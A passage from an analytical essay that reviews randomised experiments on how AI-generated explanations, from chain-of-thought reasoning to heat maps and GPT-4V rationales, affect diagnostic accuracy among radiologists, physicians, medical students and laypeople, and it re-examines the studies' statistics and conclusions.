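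The guessers were language models, and a busy doctor might learn less from an explanation than they did, or more if she knows the disease well. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test on non-medical questions, with human participants as well as models, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes their findings as positive.

Average gains of this size are too small to help a hospital predict where a model will fail, and the model may fail in the same cases where its explanation misleads. The hospital would learn more from the methods used to test rationales than from the rationales themselves. To find out whether a history of panic disorder makes the model miss blood clots, the hospital could add that history to a hundred old cases in which the patient had a clot, run each case several times with and without the history, and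 count how many suggestions change.

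## A randomised comparison of explanation formats among radiologists

Only an experiment on doctors can show whether a rationale, faithful or not, helps them reach the right diagnosis. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without advice or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average.

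Every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a quiz for doctors, and each consisted of a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists had to type a diagnosis in their own words. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

| Group | Radiologists | What GPT-4 supplied | Average length | Accuracy of the advice |
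|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24 | Nothing | | |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | One diagnosis, with a brief reason at most | 63 words | 75% |
| Ranked alternatives | 30 | Five diagnoses, most likely first, with a short justification for each | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list |
| Chain of thought | 23 | One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 189 words | 80% |

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with four days of pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal vertebrae. The correct diagnosis was uveal melanoma, a cancer of the pigmented layer of the eye. As Spitzer and colleagues show, the three prompts produced different diagnoses as well as different explanations:

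- The "diagnosis only" advice was metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and possibly from a melanoma there.
- The ranked list began with metastatic carcinoma, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory disease of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. Melanoma was not on it.
- The chain of thought concluded that the woman had an eye melanoma that had spread. One of its steps bore the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the notes mentioned only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue, not what the tissue showed.

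In this case the "diagnosis only" advice also gave reasons, in three sentences, so the experiment compares a long explanation with a very short one as much as it compares an explanation with none.

### Chain of thought came out ahead

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought against no advice | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Chain of thought against diagnosis only | 7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
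| Chain of thought against ranked alternatives | 9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |
| Diagnosis only against no advice | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Ranked alternatives against no advice | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

The second row is the most useful for judging the value of an explanation, because both groups received a single diagnosis from the same model. The difference of 7.2 points is about one and a half extra correct diagnoses out of 20. The interval almost reaches zero, so the true benefit could be tiny or twice the estimate.

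The pattern was similar regardless of the radiologists' experience or computer skills. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at specialists diagnosing cases in their own field, chain of thought raised accuracy by 13.0 points over no advice. Showing ranked alternatives raised it by 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the model is right, and so follow good advice and override bad advice. LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release from the university where several of them work, also reports that such explanations made radiologists more likely to recognise errors.

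### Did the reasoning expose errors?

The strongest evidence on this point is how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Diagnosis only | Ranked alternatives (first on the list) | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
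| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis far less often when it came with a chain of thought than when it headed a list of ranked alternatives. But there is no sign that the reasoning exposed errors when compared with showing the diagnosis only. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with chain of thought and 30.6% of the time with the diagnosis only. Across all wrong diagnoses, the diagnosis-only figure falls to about 28%.

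These percentages also depend on very few cases. GPT-4 misdiagnosed four of the 20 patients in the chain-of-thought format, five in the diagnosis-only format and seven in the ranked format (counting only the first diagnosis). The misdiagnosed patients were not all the same across formats, so some errors may have been easier to spot than others.

Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation contained an error (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, one would expect the opposite. They may have recognised the disease from the images and sensibly ignored the error.

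The chain-of-thought group's entire 7.2-point advantage came from decisions in which radiologists followed right advice. The published percentages are consistent with the chain-of-thought group following the advice in 340 of the 368 decisions where it was right, and the diagnosis-only group in 320 of 360. These make up 73.9% and 66.7% of all the decisions each group made. Correct answers given despite wrong advice made up about the same share of decisions in both groups. The chain-of-thought group reached that share with one fewer wrong diagnosis to correct, which slightly favours showing the reasoning but is far too little evidence to support a conclusion.

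Part of the chain-of-thought group's advantage came from better advice, since it received 16 correct diagnoses and the diagnosis-only group received 15. Each case counts for five percentage points. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, though a few would have solved the case without it, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for roughly three or four of the 7.2 points. The rest would come from radiologists following correct advice more often when it included reasoning.

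These results do not show that chain of thought makes GPT-4 itself more accurate, since 16 correct answers out of 20 is statistically indistinguishable from 15. A second run of the same prompts might have reversed the order. But in this experiment, the radiologists in the chain-of-thought group were working with the most accurate advice.

In the chain-of-thought group, radiologists rejected wrong advice in 64 of 92 decisions, but more than half of these rejections must have ended in another wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues report that the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, which means that fewer than 28 of the 92 decisions can have been correct. Some of the wrong diagnoses may have been close, because the researchers counted partly correct answers as wrong. For example, "metabolic toxicity" earned no credit when the answer was manganese poisoning.

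Finally, these are rates of agreement, not of reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' sense, because the radiologists gave no first answer of their own.

### The analyses that favour reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for differences in the accuracy of the advice. In a logistic regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were still higher with chain of thought, at about 1.7 times those with diagnosis only (P = 0.016) and 2.8 times those with ranked alternatives (P < 0.001). If a radiologist had an even chance of solving a case with diagnosis only, chain of thought would raise her chance to about 62%.

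This is the best evidence that the benefit did not come only from better advice. It fits the finding that the chain-of-thought group followed correct diagnoses more often. Reasoning quite possibly helps doctors accept correct suggestions they would otherwise have doubted, which would be a real benefit, though a different one from catching errors.

The regression has weaknesses. Judging from the published percentages, about half of the chains of thought that ended in a correct diagnosis contained an error, compared with two of the 15 short explanations. Adjusting for wrong explanations may therefore overstate the benefit of chain of thought if the radiologists barely noticed the errors. The result would also look more certain than it is if the regression treated each radiologist's 20 answers as independent. But a separate model that allowed for differences between radiologists and between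 cases gave results consistent with the main ones.

A stricter check used only the cases in which all three formats had a right diagnosis and explanation, or all three had a wrong one. The reported percentages fit eight of the 20 cases:

| Group | Accuracy in these cases |
|---|---|
| No advice | 77.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 89.6% |
| Chain of thought | 94.0% |
| Ranked alternatives | 95.8% |

Chain of thought had no significant advantage here, and ranked alternatives did slightly better. Spitzer and colleagues correctly point out that the check leaves out the cases in which advice made the most difference. Accuracy was so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight cases, so the check cannot show how radiologists handle errors. It does suggest that the format makes little difference when the advice is right and the case is fairly easy.

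After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and familiarity with medical AI, chain of thought was 15.1 points better than no advice. The article reports the same 7.0-point difference, with the same interval, for two separate comparisons, so one of the labels must be wrong. The 7.0 points are most likely the benefit of diagnosis only over no advice, which would put chain of thought 8.1 points ahead of diagnosis only.

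When they instead adjusted for decision time and the length of the advice and answers, that lead shrank to 2.5 points. But the format largely determined the length, so a regression can hardly separate their effects. If reasoning helps by making a radiologist spend longer on the case, adjusting for time also removes part of the benefit.

A more recent experiment gives reason to be cautious about persuasive rationales. The radiology news article *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, from AuntMinnie, describes how Song and colleagues had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases with help from GPT-5 or GPT-4o. When the model's rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). In one case the model mistook a usually benign tumour of the lining of the lung for a sarcoma.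 Its rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. The researchers did not randomise rationale quality, so some of the association may arise because a wrong diagnosis that is close to the right one is easier both to argue for and to believe.

### Why a ranked list may narrow a doctor's thinking

In this experiment, a ranked list of alternative diagnoses made radiologists more likely to err, at least when the first diagnosis on the list was wrong. One might have expected the list to protect them from error, both because doctors learn to list alternatives so that they do not settle on the first idea and because Fok and Weld argue that a user needs to see the case for each option.

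Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete, so the doctor chooses among the five instead of asking what is missing. In the case of the woman with the painful eye, a radiologist who had the list needed to think of melanoma herself, but the list could lead her to weigh lymphoma against sarcoma instead.

The idea comes from research on fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, both students and garage mechanics were insensitive to causes that the researchers had left out. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and found that people underestimate the missing causes largely because the causes on the diagram come to mind more easily. Spitzer and colleagues add that five options create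 a stronger illusion of completeness than fewer do. The 1978 study gives little support to this claim, since adding detail to the diagram had only small effects.

Narrowing also can't be the full explanation. GPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in three of the other seven, so in those three a doctor who considered only the listed options could still have chosen it. The order and wording of the list probably mattered too. In the eye case, the list of five diagnoses described metastatic carcinoma as the "best fit" and included a reason against each of the other four.

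There is also evidence that AI help can broaden the range of diagnoses a doctor considers. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had 20 clinicians work through 302 difficult published cases. Each clinician first listed possible diagnoses unaided, then revised the list using either search engines and reference works or the same tools plus AMIE, a Google language model built for diagnosis. With AMIE, the average list grew from 6.4 to 7.6 diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in 51.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% for clinicians who had only the other tools.

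The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because McDuff and colleagues asked for a list of diagnoses and Spitzer and colleagues asked for only one. Clinicians put the right diagnosis first 25.2% of the time with AMIE and 24.3% with search alone, so AMIE's advantage almost disappears by that measure. A list from a model may remind doctors of possibilities without helping them choose between them. For the breathless woman with a suspected embolism, such a list would help her doctor decide which tests to order, but would be less useful for choosing a treatment.

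### The radiologists did not notice the difference

After the last case, the radiologists in the three advice groups rated the advice as about equally helpful. Spitzer and colleagues infer that the benefit of chain of thought did not depend on the doctors' preferences. A simpler explanation is that the radiologists could not have noticed the benefit. Each saw only one format, so nobody could compare a chain of thought with a ranked list, and the procedure did not include feedback on which answers were right. A radiologist also would not notice the difference between 14 correct diagnoses and 15 or 16. The ratings are a good reason not to choose an explanation format by asking doctors how helpful they find it.

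### Small groups and an old model

With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, a few unusually good ones could have shifted the averages, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out chance differences in skill. Of the 156 people who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish. If the longer formats drove away less committed participants, the remaining groups would not have been equivalent. Everyone in a group also read the same 20 pieces of advice, which is a small sample of each format. Enlarging that sample would take more cases, or several versions of the advice for each case, rather than more radiologists.

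The experiment was a vignette study in one specialty. The researchers excluded cases they considered too easy or too difficult and did not assess how much harm a wrong answer would have done. They also set no time limit, and a radiologist with a full worklist might not read 189 words of reasoning about each scan. Even within radiology, the benefit of advice may vary. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* describes a study of brain scans in which a language model helped expert neuroradiologists only marginally.

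The experiment used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, which was already old when the article appeared. Spitzer and colleagues date the experiment to November and December 2025 in the article, but their preprint had reported the same main results in March of that year, so the radiologists probably took part in 2024. By 2025, every other model tested in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on Japan's radiology board examination. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that ranked alternatives might be more suitable with a more accurate model, because radiologists who followed its first diagnosis would be wrong less often.

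But even this old model, GPT-4, was more accurate alone on these 20 cases than any group of radiologists who used it, including the chain-of-thought group. Radiologists in that group had 189 words of reasoning to check their judgment against, yet they rejected GPT-4's correct diagnoses more often than they corrected its wrong ones. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better radiologist, because it worked from a short summary that someone had already written and images that someone had already selected.

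## Experiments that separate correct advice from incorrect advice

In the radiology trial, GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four to seven patients in each format, too few to show how an explanation affects a doctor who receives wrong advice. Other researchers have designed experiments to measure this effect by comparing advice with and without an explanation, and reporting the cases with right and wrong advice separately. Their results give the two quantities in the net-effect formula, g (the gain from explaining right advice) and h (the loss from explaining wrong advice).

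### An early trial with heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023), one of the first large trials of this kind, tested explanations that contained no words. In it, 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI prediction. In three of the six, the prediction came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. It would, for example, diagnose pneumonia because a patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map that coloured the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

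| AI input | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the damage from the biased model by about two points, which could easily be chance. They often highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, a visible clue that something was wrong, but few clinicians seem to have used it. Unlike a heat map, a written rationale contains an argument for the diagnosis.

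### Laypeople judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025 preprint) compared written rationales with heat maps and other explanations. (This is not the Xu whose team tested "decorative" reasoning.) Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article for laypeople from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the preprint's main figures.

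In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training read a short tutorial and then judged whether the mole in each of 12 photographs was a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless nevus. An image classifier supplied the advice, and the researchers picked the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the classifier's label and its confidence. One group saw nothing else, and each of the other groups also saw either a heat map, three similar images with the same label, or a short rationale by GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images.

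The classifier made the diagnosis. GPT-4V was given the resulting label, right or wrong, and asked to explain the reason for it to a layperson, briefly and using only criteria it was certain of. Its rationales therefore defended a given answer, much like the arguments that Ajwani and colleagues requested for wrong answers, and could match the classifier's real reasons only by accident. In one case, the classifier had labelled an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V listed signs of melanoma, including that one half of the mole did not match the other.

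| Shown with the label | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Change over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points, measured from people's unaided answers. The four displays rank in the same order in every column, so the more a display helped people when the advice was right, the more it hurt them when the advice was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the classifier.

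Compared with the bare prediction, the rationale added 4.8 points when the advice was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. With a classifier that is right 83.3% of the time, the net gain is about 2.9 points (0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5). The gains and losses would cancel out if the classifier were right about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)).

The gain of 2.9 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and neither were its two halves taken separately. However, rationales widened the gap between right and wrong advice significantly more than bare predictions did, by 11.3 points (95% CI 1.0 to 21.6). The study is therefore reasonably good evidence that rationales make laypeople more deferential, but weak evidence that they make them more accurate.

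The quality of the rationales did not seem to be why people deferred. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations for correctness and informativeness, though they agreed only moderately. When the classifier was right, rationales raised accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than heat maps or similar images did among low-rated explanations, with no clear difference among high-rated ones. When the classifier was wrong, confidence also matched accuracy less closely among people who had read rationales than among people who had seen the other displays.

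With AI help of any kind, people became 11.1 points better at recognising harmless moles, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy on melanomas hardly changed (+0.5 points, well within chance).

### Physicians who seldom knew the answer

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history, and entered up to three diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. A different classifier supplied the advice and was right about 79% of the time. GPT-4V again wrote the rationales, this time for readers with basic knowledge of dermatology.

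Before they saw any advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. Every form of advice helped a great deal:

| Shown with the diagnosis | Gain in accuracy of first diagnosis (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Confidence only | 25.8 |
| Similar images | 21.0 |
| Heat map | 21.6 |
| GPT-4V rationale | 17.7 |

Wrong advice changed physicians' accuracy by about two points at most. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form an opinion.

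The data do not support much of this, because the physicians had few right answers for wrong advice to change. If they were right about 11.5% of the misdiagnosed patients before seeing the advice, then following the classifier every time would have lowered their accuracy on those patients by only 11.5 points. The groups were also small, with an average of about 19 physicians for each combination of explanation and order. Twenty physicians would have made about 50 decisions with wrong advice, and would have been right beforehand in about six of them. With rationales, laypeople's accuracy fell 21.1 points from an average of about 70%, so they lost a little under a third of their right answers. The same proportional loss among the physicians would have been two decisions.

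In most of the other cases, the physician and the classifier were both wrong. A physician who switched from her own wrong diagnosis to the classifier's was following bad advice, but her accuracy on that case stayed at zero. The accuracy figures would therefore not reveal such switches, even if they were common.

Whether rationales are worse than bare predictions is also uncertain. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. The average was 8.1 points lower with rationales, but the confidence interval runs from −20.7 to +4.4. If the difference is real, it arose because physicians who read rationales made less use of correct advice (by 10.0 points), not because incorrect advice misled them more often. It would be odd, though not impossible, for a brief argument for a correct diagnosis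 to make physicians less likely to accept it.

Comparing medical students with physicians is a fairer test of expertise, because the 320 students did the same task. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that the deferential share was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037), and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

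But this label doesn't distinguish deference from ignorance. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing two cases in a row, and would then count as deferential. So a group that knows less will look more deferential even if nobody in it uses the AI's advice. The study also found that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. That may be true, but the definition would have produced the same finding anyway.

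The best result for rationales among physicians is that confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.49 across those who read them, against 0.08 without AI. The correlation persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened it. A correlation of 0.49 with the reported p value of 0.010 implies about 26 data points, so it apparently compares physicians with one another. If so, the more accurate physicians also tended to be more confident. It would be more useful to know whether each physician was more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones, since that would prompt her to recheck the wrong ones.

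### Who should answer first

In half of the conditions in both experiments, participants saw the photograph and the AI's advice together, answered, and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. In the other half, they answered alone before seeing the advice. Both orders involved the same number of decisions.

The order had no detectable effect on the final answers. Accuracy differed by half a point among laypeople and two points among physicians. The interval for the physicians runs from −9.1 to 5.0 points, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

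Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing the answer first raised the share of deferential participants. Among laypeople, the rise averaged 8.4 points across the four displays and was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19.0 points, in the display with rationales. That is three or four people in a group of 19, and the figure depends on the same faulty label.

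I still expect an early suggestion to anchor a doctor's thinking, but this experiment is not the "clear evidence" that the paper claims it is.

Having the doctor answer first has other benefits. She can compare her own view with the model's, and the hospital can record when she changed her mind and whether she was right to, which it needs to calculate RAIR and RSR. Zewe describes a variant in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. That would focus the model's output on what the doctor has overlooked. Answering first takes time, though, and in the case of the breathless woman in the emergency department, requiring it might be a nuisance if her doctor had already ordered the scan.

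### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with participants who already knew a good deal about the task. They were 257 medical students in their clinical years at a large teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student answered 15 exam questions that asked for the right drug from five options, for a total of 3,855 decisions. In a preliminary test, the students averaged 61.7%. GPT-4o answered all 817 questions in the bank and got 73.4% right.

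The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drug options, saw GPT-4o's advice, and then divided the points again. They earned more money the closer their points came to the truth. "Accuracy" here is the share of points on the right drug, so it reflects small losses of confidence as well as changes of answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to see the advice with or without an explanation. GPT-4o explained its own answers, unlike GPT-4V in the dermatology study.

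| GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) |
| Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

When the advice is right 73% of the time, the net effect is a gain of about 3.3 points, and the break-even accuracy is about 44%. The benefit when the advice is right and the harm when it is wrong are both statistically clear, so this is the strongest evidence that rationales from a language model can help or harm. One would expect this of any argument that readers find persuasive and cannot fully check, though Khanna and colleagues call it a paradox.

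Splitting the decisions by the student's first answer makes the pattern clearer:

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second row corresponds roughly to RAIR and the third to RSR. Explanations improved the result in the second row by about 14 points and worsened the result in the third by about 14 points. The average still improves, for the same reason as in the invented experiment with 200 patients.

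The students in the third row had made the right drug their first choice, but an unexplained wrong suggestion left only 35.7% of their points on it. The explanation lowered that share by another 14.4 percentage points, so leaving it out would have reduced the harm from the suggestion but not prevented it.

According to their instructions, the students learned the right answer at the end of every case. This gave them more chances than most doctors get to find out when GPT-4o was unreliable, but explanations still misled them.

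### A model of persuasiveness

Khanna and colleagues explain the results with a small change to Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of belief a student puts on a drug before GPT-4o recommends it. GPT-4o is right 73% of the time, and the model assumes that its errors fall equally on the other four options, at 6.75% each. The student's belief in the recommended drug should then be:

**belief after advice = (p × 0.73 × w) ÷ (p × 0.73 × w + (1 − p) × 0.0675)**

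The weight w measures the explanation's persuasive effect. It equals 1 when there is no explanation, and otherwise e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how easily the student is swayed by explanations that seem good. A student who initially puts 30% probability on the drug should move to 82% after advice without an explanation, and to 90% if an explanation doubles the weight.

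The crucial assumption is that explanations seem equally good, on average, whether the advice is right or wrong, in which case w should stay at 1 by Bayes' rule. Nobody rated the rationales in this experiment, so the assumption is untested. It fits these students fairly well but is probably too strong for experts, since better diagnoses came with better reasoning in the comparison of ten models on inpatient diagnoses.

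The researchers also used the formula in reverse to infer how accurate each student believed GPT-4o to be. With explanations, students updated as if it were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The abstract presents the first figure as a 15.2-point overestimate for "explained AI". Students who saw no explanation also overestimated GPT-4o's accuracy, by 10.9 points, so the explanation added only 4.3 points.

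Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, but the implied-accuracy figures don't show this. The gap between right and wrong advice is 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. Khanna and colleagues point out that explanations made students' beliefs move further, and that this increase was larger when the advice was wrong. But wrong advice contradicts a student's first answer more often than right advice does, which leaves more room for her beliefs to move. Students without explanations also moved further when the advice was wrong.

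Explanations raised students' confidence from 0.890 to 0.922 when the advice was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. The researchers measured confidence by how far students concentrated their points on one option, on a scale from 0.2 to 1. A doctor who is surer of a wrong prescription has less reason to look it up or ask a colleague.

### Stated probabilities

Half of the students saw a single recommendation. The others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate for a 68-year-old man with high blood fats and a previous heart attack. Showing probabilities seemed to make explanations of wrong advice more harmful. These explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when probabilities were shown and by 3.1 points when they were not.

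The levels give a different impression from the differences:

| When GPT-4o was wrong | Points on the right drug |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, no explanation | 18.2% |
| Probabilities, with explanation | 11.6% |
| Single recommendation, no explanation | 10.4% |
| Single recommendation, with explanation | 7.3% |

When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation removed most of the benefit of showing probabilities, but students who saw both still did better than students who saw a single recommendation without an explanation. Part of the benefit of probabilities may have come from the second drug on the list, which was sometimes the right one. Given the standard errors, the difference between losses of 6.6 and 3.1 points could be due to chance.

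Probabilities also had a drawback. When GPT-4o was right, students with explanations put 91.7% of their points on the right drug if they saw probabilities and 95.6% if they saw a single recommendation. Overall, students who saw a single recommendation with an explanation did best, putting 72.1% of their points on the right drug, but even they would have done slightly better by always putting all their points on GPT-4o's choice.

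### Better students had more to lose

Khanna and colleagues divided the students by the accuracy and by the confidence of their first answers:

| First answers | Effect when advice was right | Effect when advice was wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate, confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.3 |
| More accurate, unsure | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
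| Less accurate, unsure | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

They call the second group "humble experts" and the third "overconfident novices", and argue that explanations reward unjustified confidence and punish sound judgment. These labels make the claim sound better established than it is. All of these people were students, and in the regression, the extra harm to more accurate students when the advice was wrong was 9.3 points (standard error 6.3), which is not statistically significant.

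More accurate students also had more points on the right drug to lose. When GPT-4o was wrong and gave no explanation, the more accurate but unsure students kept 22.4% of their points on the right drug. Adding an explanation lowered that share by 12.4 percentage points, a 55% loss. For the less accurate but confident students, it fell from 8.6% by 3.7 percentage points, a 43% loss. The other two groups lost 32% (more accurate) and 28% (less accurate) of their shares. Explanations may well have been somewhat more harmful to the more accurate students, but most of the difference in the table comes from how much each group kept on the right drug without an explanation.

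### Explaining only some of the advice

If explanations help some people and harm others, a hospital could show them selectively. Khanna and colleagues used their estimates to simulate two such policies but did not test either with students.

| Policy | Gain where explanations are shown | Share who see them | Gain averaged over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain all advice | 3.3 | 100% | 3.3 |
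| Explain only when GPT-4o is confident | 4.4 | 52% of cases | about 2.3 |
| Explain only to less accurate students | 4.7 | 50% of students | about 2.4 |

The researchers compare the figures in the second column and conclude that selective explanation is better. But a policy that explains half of the advice produces no gain in the other half, and averaged over all cases, both selective policies do worse than explaining everything. They make the same mistake in the benchmark for a policy with perfect foresight, listing its gain as 6.3 points. Explaining only correct advice would bring 6.3 points in 73% of cases and nothing in the rest, or 4.6 points overall.

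The dollar figures are no more reliable. The paper values universal explanation at $1.82 billion a year and the competence-based policy at $2.59 billion, assuming 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. With a gain of 3.3 points, those assumptions give about $180 billion, a hundred times the paper's figure for universal explanation. The estimates also apply an effect measured in Wuhan students answering exam questions about drugs to diagnoses worldwide.

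A more basic weakness of the policy based on the model's confidence is that GPT-4o's confidence hardly distinguished right advice from wrong. The model was right in 74.4% of the cases where it was confident enough to qualify, against 73.4% overall, so the hospital could not use its confidence to decide which explanations to withhold. If a later model's confidence were informative, the hospital could use it to flag or withhold the doubtful advice itself, which would do more good than withholding the explanations.

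Adjusting explanations to the reader is more promising, but the case for hiding them from good doctors is weak. Among the most accurate quarter of the students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.2 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 10.0 points when it was wrong. With advice that is right 73% of the time, these figures give a net gain of 0.4 points, though the paper reports a loss of 2.0. A hospital would also have to measure each doctor's competence on the relevant kind of case, then tell its best doctors that they may not see the model's reasons. Those doctors would have some grounds to object, since they are responsible for the decision.

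### Does expertise protect?

In the two language model studies, rationales made people with little or moderate knowledge (laypeople and students) follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. Because most of the advice was correct, average accuracy rose, clearly among the students and less certainly among the laypeople. The findings on experts seem to conflict. Xu and colleagues found that physicians resisted incorrect advice, while Khanna and colleagues found that explanations of incorrect advice harmed the more competent students most.

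| Participants | Added to the advice | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (Xu and colleagues) | Rationale | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | Rationale | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Rationale | −10.0 | +2.8 |

Neither figure for the physicians is distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the tasks could explain the whole conflict between the studies. The physicians were right 11.5% of the time unaided, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The better students were right much more often unaided, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy somewhat. In both studies, the harm occurred where people had known the answer.

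Other features of the tasks support the same conclusion. The first study scored a physician's typed diagnosis of a rash as right or wrong. The second measured how strongly students believed in a drug, so it could detect harm that the first would have missed, such as a student losing ten points of belief in the right drug but still preferring it. The explanations also differed in how easily readers could check them. GPT-4V described what was visible in a photograph, so a physician could look to see whether the rash had a scaly border. GPT-4o's case for a drug depended on treatment targets and drug effects that a student might only half remember.

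Expertise gives little protection against wrong advice. The hospital clinicians in the JAMA trial were right 73% of the time unaided, and the biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. In the radiology trial, whether wrong advice came with a rationale made almost no difference to experts, though the trial had very few such cases.

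Explanations can help experts on average. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when an AI system gave them only predictions and 82.7% when it also gave explanations. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The system was not a language model, and the averages combine correct and incorrect advice.

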